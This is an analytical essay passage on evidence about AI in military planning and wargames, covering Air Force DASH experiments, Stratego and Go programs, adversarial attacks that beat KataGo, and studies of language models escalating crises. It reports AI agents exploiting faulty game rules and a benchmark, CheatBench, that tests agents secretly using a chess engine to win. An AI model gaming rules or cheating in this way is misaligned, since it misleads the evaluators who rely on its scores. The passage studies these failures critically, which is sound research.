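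Poor judgement is also easy to miss when it comes with accurate predictions. If the blockade model is right about Red's shipping nine times out of ten, Blue's ministers may also trust the value it assigns to the island, although the shipping records contain no evidence about that value. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "decision laundering" among the ways wargames using language models can fail. The term could apply to a staff that had already chosen the blockade and presented it as the finding of a neutral machine. Matlin opposes using such games to inform planning, policy or crisis response unless outsiders can audit a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. For now he would use open-ended wargames to look for faults in the AI systems that influence decisions.

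## Do AI systems already plan and play better than people?

In September 2025, the US Air Force gave the same planning problems to AI tools and to military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The experiment, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH-3), took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. In January 2026, the Air Force announced that the best tool had beaten the people on speed and quality. Supporters of adoption, who previously relied on forecasts, can now cite this result as evidence.

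### DASH-3

Six companies and one in-house Air Force team brought tools. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after their own were attacked, to stranger ones, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. People and software worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which set out the commander's aims and included spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat its target.

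In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute, "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

The 19 minutes cover only generating options, not choosing one or turning it into orders, and Henley doesn't say how many options people wrote in that time. The two claims about the tools' speed are also slightly inconsistent. A 90 per cent cut would leave 1.9 minutes, but finishing within one minute requires a cut of about 95 per cent. The Air Force may have used different baselines for the two figures.

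Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley doesn't name the judges or explain what made a plan valid. If the judges knew which plans came from software, or worked for the office developing it, their judgments are weaker evidence than blind judgments from outsiders.

The headline figures also compare the best of several tools with typical people, so some of the winner's lead could be luck. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and each wrote 30 plans, the highest scorer would on average reach about 93 per cent. Luck on this scale can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to doubt that the winner would score 97 per cent again. The Air Force published no scores for the other tools, which may have scored anywhere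 below the winner, even below the people.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the problems were designed to take people outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They usually worked with classified networks and real performance data, but here they had unclassified substitutes. The organisers deliberately put them under time pressure, and some forgot or misremembered the briefing, which Ohlund said the computer does not do.

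The winning company had also prepared the briefing for its software by putting all the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. The under-a-minute figure covers only the time the tool took to generate plans, not this preparation. The simulation handled weather poorly, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

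Supporters of adoption could reply that war is also unfamiliar and stressful, so a test that overloads people is fair. This answers the complaint about stress well but is less convincing about the data. A staff at war would have systems it had practised on for years, and data on the performance of enemy missiles would not arrive in tidy spreadsheets. A fairer test would give experienced staff their usual systems and give the software reports that are late, incomplete and sometimes false.

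The value of the tool's lead also depends on whether the commander can recognise an invalid plan. If three human plans each have an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent. A commander who can tell which plans are valid will therefore usually have one to choose. If she can't tell and picks at random, she gets an invalid plan 52 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent with the best tool.

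Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own.

### One step of thirteen

DASH-3 tested only part of planning. The Air Force divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and generating courses of action is one of them. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would last 247 minutes, or just over four hours. Making one step ten times faster saves nine tenths of a thirteenth:

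0.9 × 1/13 ≈ 0.07

That is about 7 per cent of the total, or 17 minutes. Even a tool that produced options instantly would save only 19.

The steps are unlikely to take equal time. If generating options took up 40 per cent of the process, making it ten times faster would save 36 per cent of the total. Developers could also build tools for the other 12 steps. If all 13 ran ten times faster, the four hours would shrink to about 25 minutes. But mistakes could build up. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time, their errors were independent and nobody checked their work, all 13 would be right only about 67 per cent of the time. People would have to spend some of the saved time checking.

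### The tests before and after

The earlier sprints produced less impressive plans. In DASH-1, in the summer of 2025, a mixed American and Canadian staff played one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force said AI made their decisions seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*). The machines made about as many errors as people. Because the staff always played without AI first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half of them start with AI would have separated the two effects.

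In DASH-2, people and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. People wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, or 400 times as many per minute. But Major General Robert Claude said the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather. Noticing such an error takes more expertise than rejecting an absurd plan. Claude blamed the two weeks the developers had to build their tools, and expected later versions to do better.

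The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both accounts could be true if the human plans also contained mistakes. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

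Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of these were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to check them all. A staff would do better with five good plans that differ in important ways. The tests did not measure how many of the 300 differed in this way.

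The tools went from matching people in the first two sprints to beating them two to one in the third. Better software is one possible reason. Another is that the third sprint's problems were much harder for the people, who failed more than half the time. The published figures don't show how much each contributed, because the Air Force changed the problems, the people and the tools at the same time.

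Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a later sprint compared a crew's performance with and without the companies' tools, using software from the Air Force Research Laboratory to measure each run. This test is closer to how militaries intend to use the tools. Ohlund said the experiments were also moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Counting valid plans will be less informative for these problems, because two plans may both be workable even though one risks more pilots and the other takes a day longer. Judges will have to decide which is better.

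### Games with hidden pieces

Game-playing systems have a clearer record, because a game's rules determine who won. Some can now also handle hidden forces, which chess doesn't have.

Hidden information makes it harder to choose a move. Suppose Blue can send the island's supply ship through a deep northern channel or a shallow southern one, and Red has enough cutters to block only one. Neither side knows the other's choice in advance. The table gives the chance that the ship gets through.

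| | Red blocks the north | Red blocks the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes north** | 0% | 100% |
| **Blue goes south** | 60% | 0% |

North is the better channel, but if Blue always uses it, Red will always block it and no water will arrive. If Blue goes north with probability *p*, the ship's chance of success is 0.6(1 − *p*) when Red blocks the north and *p* when Red blocks the south. Blue is safest when these chances are equal, at *p* = 0.375, so it should go north three times in eight. The ship then gets through 37.5 per cent of the time whatever Red does.

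In chess, the value of a move depends on the position on the board, but here the value of going north also depends on how often Blue would have gone south. This can keep a program that learns by playing itself from improving. The program learns that going north works, its opponent learns to block the north, the program switches to south, the opponent follows, and the cycle can repeat.

In Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War, players can see all the pieces but not each other's intentions. The seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, so any of them may have lied. Meta's 2022 program Cicero combined a language model that wrote the messages with a planning program that chose the moves. It ranked among the top 10 per cent of players in an online league, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA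 fait tomber Stratego*, but its creator called it human-level rather than superhuman.

Stratego is a board wargame in which two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the other's flag. A piece reveals its rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. The techniques behind the best poker programs need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they were impractical for Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the all-time top three on the Gravon games platform that year, but it does not show that DeepNash could beat the best humans.

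A program called Ataraxos did so in July 2025. Its designers describe it in a paper that *Nature* published in its issue of 1 October 2026: Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It works as follows:

1. One neural network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. The program plays itself and makes the choices that led to wins more probable.
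2. To stop it going round in circles, the designers use regularisation, a part of the training that keeps the program from committing too heavily to one choice. Early on, they combine strong regularisation with large changes to the networks. Later they reduce both together.
3. A "belief network" learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The program can check these guesses during training, since it knows both sides' pieces when it plays itself.
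4. In a match, it uses the belief network to generate several plausible layouts of the enemy's pieces. It tries its possible moves against each layout, estimates how well they would turn out, adjusts its probabilities and then picks a move.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for over 600 weeks. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. The researchers paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

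Hill and Gerras wanted proof that a machine was "better than the best". Ataraxos met that standard in the game it was built to play, but DASH-3 did not test its tools against the Air Force's best planners on familiar problems.

Ataraxos was also cheap to train. Root.cz's *AI poráží nejlepšího hráče hry stratego* reports that it trained for a week on 16 graphics processors, and that its belief network took four more days on four of them. The total cost was an estimated $8,000. DeepNash, an older program, used 1,024 of Google's chips for three months, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices. A small country could easily afford to train Ataraxos, though the $8,000 excludes the researchers' salaries and the work of building the simulator.

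A similar result came in Generals.io, a faster, real-time strategy game in which players expand across a map without seeing most of their opponent's forces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

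Games with hidden information, such as Stratego, are closer to war than chess is. Players have to scout, bluff and risk a unit to learn what it faces. In Stratego, an attack that loses a piece can still be worthwhile if it reveals the enemy's strongest one. One reason for thinking that machines could not command was that they needed to see the whole board, and their success in these games removes it.

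Stratego differs from war in other ways too. A player knows exactly how many pieces of each rank the enemy started with, and the rules determine the outcome of every fight. Both players are trying to capture the other's flag, and no ally or parliament can change that aim halfway through. Ataraxos also played 163 million practice games, using a simulator that makes millions of moves per second. Sokota and colleagues say that their approach puts practical AI within reach for problems that have "fast, accurate simulators". A strike on known targets might qualify, but nobody has an accurate simulator of how Red's president would react to a sunken cutter. Wins in a simulator also may not carry over to real fighting.

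### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps University's "Mindgame" tournament, a more military contest, is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, defence civilians and allied personnel will play online against an AI opponent built by the company Strategy Robot. They will play two scenarios in Command Professional Edition, a detailed digital wargame. One is a battle between two aircraft carrier groups and the other involves a drone swarm.

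The announcement calls the tournament a step towards bringing "Super Intelligence" into wargaming. That is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*), so the phrase doesn't indicate how strong the opponent is. The Marines say that the AI is not scripted, and that it uses game theory to anticipate moves and change its strategy during play.

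Players must complete at least five games in each of the two scenarios, and may play many more if software licences are available. The organisers will average each player's five highest scores in each scenario and combine the two averages, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This scoring encourages practice, but it makes the standings a poor measure of whether people or machines play better.

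Suppose a player's score in each game is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Someone who plays five games can expect an average of 50, while an equally good player who plays 20 and keeps the best five can expect about 86. The rankings would reward the second player for playing more games, and a table of people's best games would make the AI look weaker than it was.

The university will select players partly for their wargaming experience and will prefer applicants who already know the software, so they may be much better at the game than the average officer. But few will have practised as much as the AI. A scenario may also favour one side, in which case the scores will partly depend on which side the AI was given.

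The organisers could make the results much more useful by publishing every game. Analysts could then compare people's first attempts with their later ones to see whether they had found a trick that beats the AI. Niemeijer had a similar chance to study Ataraxos and won only once. The university could also have people play each other from both sides of the same scenarios to find out how balanced the scenarios are. There can be no final standings before April 2027.

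### An AI security council

The machines in these contests did not have to decide whether to fight. A wargame at George Mason University in December 2023 came closer to testing that decision. Two versions of a US National Security Council committee faced the same crisis. One was made up of people, many of them former officials, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played the other. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the results.

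The crisis began with an American destroyer, the USS *Barry*, broken down near the Taiwan Strait and surrounded by Chinese ships. GPT-4 played all nine committee members and made recommendations for the group. Staff from the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns.

The human committee threatened force, prepared to escort merchant ships and imposed heavy sanctions. It took one idea from the 1980s, when the US Navy escorted tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. GPT-4 preferred diplomacy, better cyber defences and preparations for humanitarian aid. The China team backed down against the human committee but invaded the Kinmen and Matsu islands when it faced GPT-4, which it thought was less willing to fight. It took the islands to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan itself.

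The game is weak evidence that people made better strategic decisions. Each committee played only once. Americans played the Chinese side, and they could hear some of the human committee's discussions, which may have shown them how determined it was. Another Chinese team might have answered the escorts by opening fire, which would have made the same human decisions look reckless. Comparing how readily AI decision-makers and people escalate would require more games.

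Both committees' reasoning is more informative than the final result. The people decided that Kinmen and Matsu were indefensible and concentrated on Taiwan's main island. GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid response around the small islands, but too late to change the China team's opinion of it. It also still put the safety of American personnel first after the *Barry* had recovered, while the people moved on to keeping the strait open. But it suggested evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, which the human players said they would have considered and often adopted.

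GPT-4 left many of its forms unfinished. At the start it ranked the goals of only four of the nine committee members. Jaffer and Jones don't know whether asking again would have helped, because the staff chose not to repeat questions. The model had no special training, and much stronger models have appeared since. The game is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it still shows how differently two committees can treat the same facts.

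### How the answer changes with the level of decision

At the tactical level, the best systems can already outperform people on some well-defined problems. Programs that learn by self-play beat champions at games with hidden forces, and at least one planning tool beat trained personnel at writing options under difficult conditions. Neither result shows that a machine could run a real air battle from start to finish, but whether machines can plan as well as officers now depends on the planning task and the officers.

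The evidence is much thinner at the operational level. DASH-3's plans covered single problems within an hour. A campaign planner must decide which of those problems get scarce tankers and ships, and what to save for next week. In the US Navy's Global 21 game, Compton and colleagues found that AI analysis tools struggled to identify which decisions mattered to the campaign. Those tools were analysing the game rather than planning it, so this is only indirect evidence of weakness in planning. A direct test would have software and experienced staffs each plan the same month-long campaign, and judges assess the plans without knowing who wrote them.

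None of these results shows that AI is better than people at the strategic level. Cicero reached human level in a game with fixed aims, and GPT-4 played only one crisis scenario.

A trial that could settle the question would use many new crisis scenarios, written after the models were trained so that none of them had read about the scenarios. The organisers would assign each crisis at random to experienced former leaders, to an AI system, or to former leaders with an AI adviser, an arrangement that Jaffer and Jones also suggest testing. A government, or people acting as one, would state its priorities in advance, including how much risk of war it would accept. All three kinds of decision-maker would pursue those priorities, and the trial would measure how well each did.

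Specialists on the rival country would play its side from a separate building. They would receive all decisions in the same format and after the same delay, so that they couldn't tell which came from a machine. Independent judges would mark each decision before learning how the crisis ended, so that they wouldn't reward a reckless threat just because it worked.

The trial would have to be large. If human committees reached an acceptable outcome in 50 per cent of games and AI committees in 65 per cent, the organisers would need about 170 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With nine people on each committee, the human games alone would have 1,530 seats to fill.

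Even 170 games could miss a rare disaster. If an AI committee started an avoidable nuclear war in one game in 1,000, the trial would have about an 84 per cent chance of including no such war. The organisers would need roughly 3,000 games without one to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Software could play that many games against itself in a few days, but this would not test it against the specialists.

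## Does skill in a simulated war carry over to a real one?

Even a trial with thousands of games would show only how well an AI plays the game its organisers wrote. The rules fix what counts as winning, and the adjudication depends on its designers' beliefs about things like how often a missile hits. If those beliefs are wrong, the AI learns to win under conditions that don't match a real war. There are very few real cases against which to check those beliefs at the strategic level, and a real enemy will look for moves the designers left out.

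### Winning through a faulty rule

Suppose the designers of a game about the disputed island let each of Red's six coastguard cutters stop one vessel a day. They expect Blue to send two or three large ships, so the limit seems harmless. An AI playing Blue instead loads 120 tonnes of water into 30 fishing boats, four tonnes in each. The cutters stop six boats, the other 24 deliver 96 tonnes, and Blue wins every time. A real cutter might stop five small boats in a day, in which case the six cutters would stop all 30 and the garrison would get no water.

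The score doesn't distinguish this trick from a good plan. A human umpire would probably object the first time she saw it, but nobody watches the millions of games in self-play training. Having the AI play Red too doesn't help, because the same limit still applies, so the AI can never discover that a cutter could stop a second boat.

Language models can also win in ways the organisers forgot to forbid. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for this behaviour, gives AI agents a favourable chess or Go position against a strong program that it presents as another model's agent. The organisers want to measure the agent's own play, but the rules don't explicitly forbid help from a chess engine, and a win with that help would be weak evidence of how well the agent plays.

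### From the simulator to the aircraft

Air combat offers the best chance to see which skills carry over from a simulator to the real world. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulated close-range air combat. A program by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' programs and then an experienced F-16 pilot by 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, had also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course.

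*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the Lockheed team, describes the simulator. The simulator gave every program the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor errors. An aircraft damaged its opponent without firing bullets, whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from the aircraft's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, which comes to 0.1 at 2,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet.

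This formula favours a pilot who gets very close with the nose pointed at the enemy. Heron's program won by facing its opponents and shooting, which fighter pilots don't typically do, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a rival program. In a real aircraft, a head-on attack risks a collision and the pilot's life. The 5–0 score can't show whether the tactic was a real discovery or a product of the formula.

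The human pilot also flew in a virtual reality headset, which is not how pilots normally train. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", as Fortune (2020) reported. But in a speech opening the competition, David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

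The next step was to put such software into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 it flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and practised defensive manoeuvres before attempting nose-to-nose attacks. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports these details but gives no score, so the flights are good evidence that the software could fly a dogfight safely but don't show whether it would have beaten the pilots.

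The AI also had help that an enemy would not provide. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries, among other things. The aircraft had its first live sensor test in April 2026, when an AI used infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), and the Air Force has not yet added a radar. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but doesn't report how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

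Mistakes are also more dangerous in the air. Dropping below 1,000 feet lost a program the game in the simulator, but in the X-62A it could kill the crew. Engineers therefore built separate software to keep the aircraft within safe limits whatever commands it received. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that this software passed all 14 tests in September 2024, including some in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. An experiment alongside the 2026 intercepts tested updated limits with an AI agent.

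Some of the skill carried over, but getting from the 5–0 win to intercepts with a live sensor took nearly six years, even though engineers already understood the physics well and could correct their mistakes quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory flies its AI agents to measure how live flight differs from the simulator, then updates them and flies them again within hours. Developers can't test and correct a strategic adviser this way, because each test would require starting a real war.

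### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also change a game partway through. In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise with more than 13,500 service members, to test new ideas for fast, high-technology warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an invented Gulf state. General William Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, had promised "free play" in which Red could win, according to an Army Times report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

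Van Riper read Blue's ultimatum, watched its fleet gather and decided to strike first. Blue could intercept radio messages, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights to launch aircraft. Cruise missiles, some from patrol boats and converted civilian craft, overwhelmed the defences of a 16-ship fleet, according to an account quoted by OODA Loop. The National Security Archive (2024) says the battle group's defeat took ten minutes.

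The exercise's control staff then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they reached this number by working out the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. His account is in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024.

Reviving the fleet was defensible, since thousands of people still had training to do, and Van Riper had expected it from his experience of earlier games. The restrictions that followed did more to weaken the exercise as a test. From 29 July the director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to Red's chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them before a parachute drop. Only Blue could start a fight on land at night. The director also barred Red from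 using chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the control staff had Red's forces on two of them surrender.

U.S. Joint Forces Command called Millennium Challenge 2002 the most extensive and realistic assessment of its ideas to date. But the command admitted in its own review that it had constrained free play so that Blue would win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

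Red's early victory was itself only a game result, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet. Van Riper, who had reason to defend the victory, also recorded a fault that had helped him. The linked simulations had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down Red's air-launched missiles. The fault explains little of the defeat, because when an expert removed all the hits from those air-launched missiles, Blue lost only one ship fewer.

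An AI trained on the official result would learn that a mass missile attack sinks four minor ships. A military testing an AI commander it had already paid for might also be tempted to adjust the rules. If the AI lost its fleet on the first day, organisers could restore the ships to keep the exercise on schedule and later count the game as a win.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and these programs won without any change to the rules. The attackers could get the copy's response to any position but had no access to its internal workings.

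Their first attacker won by exploiting a scoring rule. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and lured KataGo into passing. The attacker then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, although its training took only 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. Human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before they count, so the trick is of little use in their games, just as the 30 fishing boats would be of little use to a real navy.

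The researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts who learned the trick could consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

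A Go teacher can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the trap, which suggests that a program should be able to learn to avoid it too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows the results when the defending program examined about 65,000 positions per move.

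| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Training on known attacks did make KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, and new attacks became harder to find. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched little, but in only 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or updating the program as opponents learn, and leave both for future work.

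The attacks matter for military AI because an average win rate does not show this kind of weakness. Suppose an AI commander wins 99 per cent of battles against ordinary opponents but 3 per cent against an enemy who knows its weakness, while a human staff wins 60 per cent against either. The AI is the better choice only if the chance that the enemy knows the weakness is below about 41 per cent. Ordinary test games provide no information about that chance.

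A real enemy would find the attack harder to prepare. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo, but Red might never obtain a copy of Blue's software and would get few chances to try a trick in battle. Secrecy helps less if Blue buys a commercial model that Red can buy too. Human commanders also have blind spots, but an officer who loses a fleet to a trick can change her approach the next day, while a program stays vulnerable to the same trick until someone updates it.

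### False precision

Software can also make a wargame's results look more reliable than they are. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that adding AI and simulation commonly has this effect. If an expert umpire rules that a carrier survived a missile attack, the players can ask why and dispute the answer. They are more likely to accept a computer's figure without question, even if it depends on guesses hidden in the code.

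Suppose four missiles reach a carrier, and the program assumes that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of hitting. It then calculates a 24.01 per cent chance that all four miss. If the true chance per missile could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, the carrier's chance of escaping every hit lies between about 13 and 41 per cent. The decimal places make the result look measured when it depends on a guess, and a simulation of a full campaign contains thousands of such guesses.

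The three also worry that players will try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about a human enemy. They would still use the software, for example to simulate likely engagements before the game so that umpires have a range of results to draw on.

Defenders of the technology can reply that nobody has validated human judgement in wargames either. Panda and Reddie, who are sceptical of AI players, acknowledge that nuclear-armed states have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there is no such war to check a game against. They also say that wargamers still disagree about how to do analytical games at all. Compton and his co-authors quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. But he said this after the war, and the officers had played it "in so many different ways"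 that some game was likely to resemble what happened. The games may have prepared the officers well without helping them predict which version of the war would happen.

The reply is fair, but it is no reason to trust the software more. It mainly shows that both methods need checking, and each is easier to check in some ways. Organisers can rerun a program with a hit chance of 20 per cent and then 40 per cent, but repeating a game like this would exhaust a panel of experts. Players can question a panel in the room, but only if the organisers let them. In Millennium Challenge, people ruled that Blue had lost four ships, and the public waited 22 years to read Van Riper's account of how they decided.

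### Evidence that would count

One way to test an AI outside a game is to have it forecast real events. Blue could ask its AI and its diplomats the same 200 questions about Red over a year, such as whether cutters will approach the island this month. It could score each answer as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong answers score worst. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

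A good average score over 200 questions would be better evidence that the AI understands Red than a thousand simulated victories would be. But most of the questions would concern ordinary months, and Red may behave differently in a crisis. Blue would also learn nothing about how Red would have responded to actions Blue didn't take. The scores measure prediction, so they would not show whether the AI could judge what the island is worth.

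Games would be better evidence if the AI had to play under rules it had never seen. Several teams could write their own versions of the island dispute, with different assumptions about missiles, weather and Red's patience, and keep them secret until the match. An AI that relied on 30 fishing boats would fail in any version where a cutter could stop five of them. A self-play program might need retraining for each version, and the organisers should count that time because in a war the fighting would continue during retraining. If an AI did well under all the versions, its success would be less likely to depend on one designer's mistake, though it could still depend on a mistake that all the designers shared.

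The organisers should also pay outsiders to beat the AI, and pay them more for each new way of doing it. Years of ordinary play hadn't exposed KataGo's weakness, and researchers found it by training programs to beat it. The outsiders would need a copy of the AI, plenty of computing power and permission to use unorthodox tactics. The organisers should fix the rules in advance and give the final say to umpires who don't work for the office buying the system, so that nobody could restore a sunken fleet to protect the AI's score. They should also repeat the contest after every repair, because new attackers beat each of the repaired Go programs.

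Even then, if the outsiders failed to break the AI, Blue would learn only that breaking it costs more than they had to spend. If the outsiders had $1 million, Blue would still have to guess what weaknesses Red could find with $100 million.

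## Do AI decision-makers escalate more than people?

An AI commander that outsiders couldn't beat might still be dangerous if it won by escalating, which means increasing the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to the use of nuclear weapons. To learn whether AI systems escalate more than people, researchers need to give both the same crisis, but most studies test only AI systems.

### From RAND's games to language models

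The suspicion that machines are quicker to use nuclear weapons dates from the 1950s, when two divisions of the RAND Corporation ran rival games about nuclear confrontation. According to War on the Rocks' *MAD COWs and Practical Wisdom*, both divisions called theirs the Cold War Game. The mathematicians left out the ethics of nuclear war because they wanted reproducible results, while the social scientists included ethical concerns and got less certain results.

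Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) covers the history of that dispute. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. The paper describes the usual explanation, that computers lack moral values and empathy, as an assumption. The early programs may instead have applied the values their designers gave them. If a score counts destroyed missiles but not dead civilians, a program will favour a strike, whereas a human player may refuse for reasons that aren't in the rules.

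RAND later automated the leaders as well as the calculations. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) describes machine players whose reasons for acting were explicit and reproducible, so people could debate them. Language models also generate reasons for their choices, but an analyst who dislikes a choice can't look up the rule that produced it and change that rule.

In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models make decisions for invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. This shows that models can escalate without being ordered to, but it doesn't show that people would have escalated less in the same game.

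### Experts and models in the same crisis

In the published version of their study, Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison with 107 national security experts in 21 teams and two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An enlarged version has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o.

An American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advise the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. On the first move, the teams set the rules for a new AI weapon that can fire automatically. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams choose a response. They have 21 possible actions across the two moves, none of them nuclear. Each model played the same game separately by writing out a discussion among six imaginary players and then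 choosing for them.

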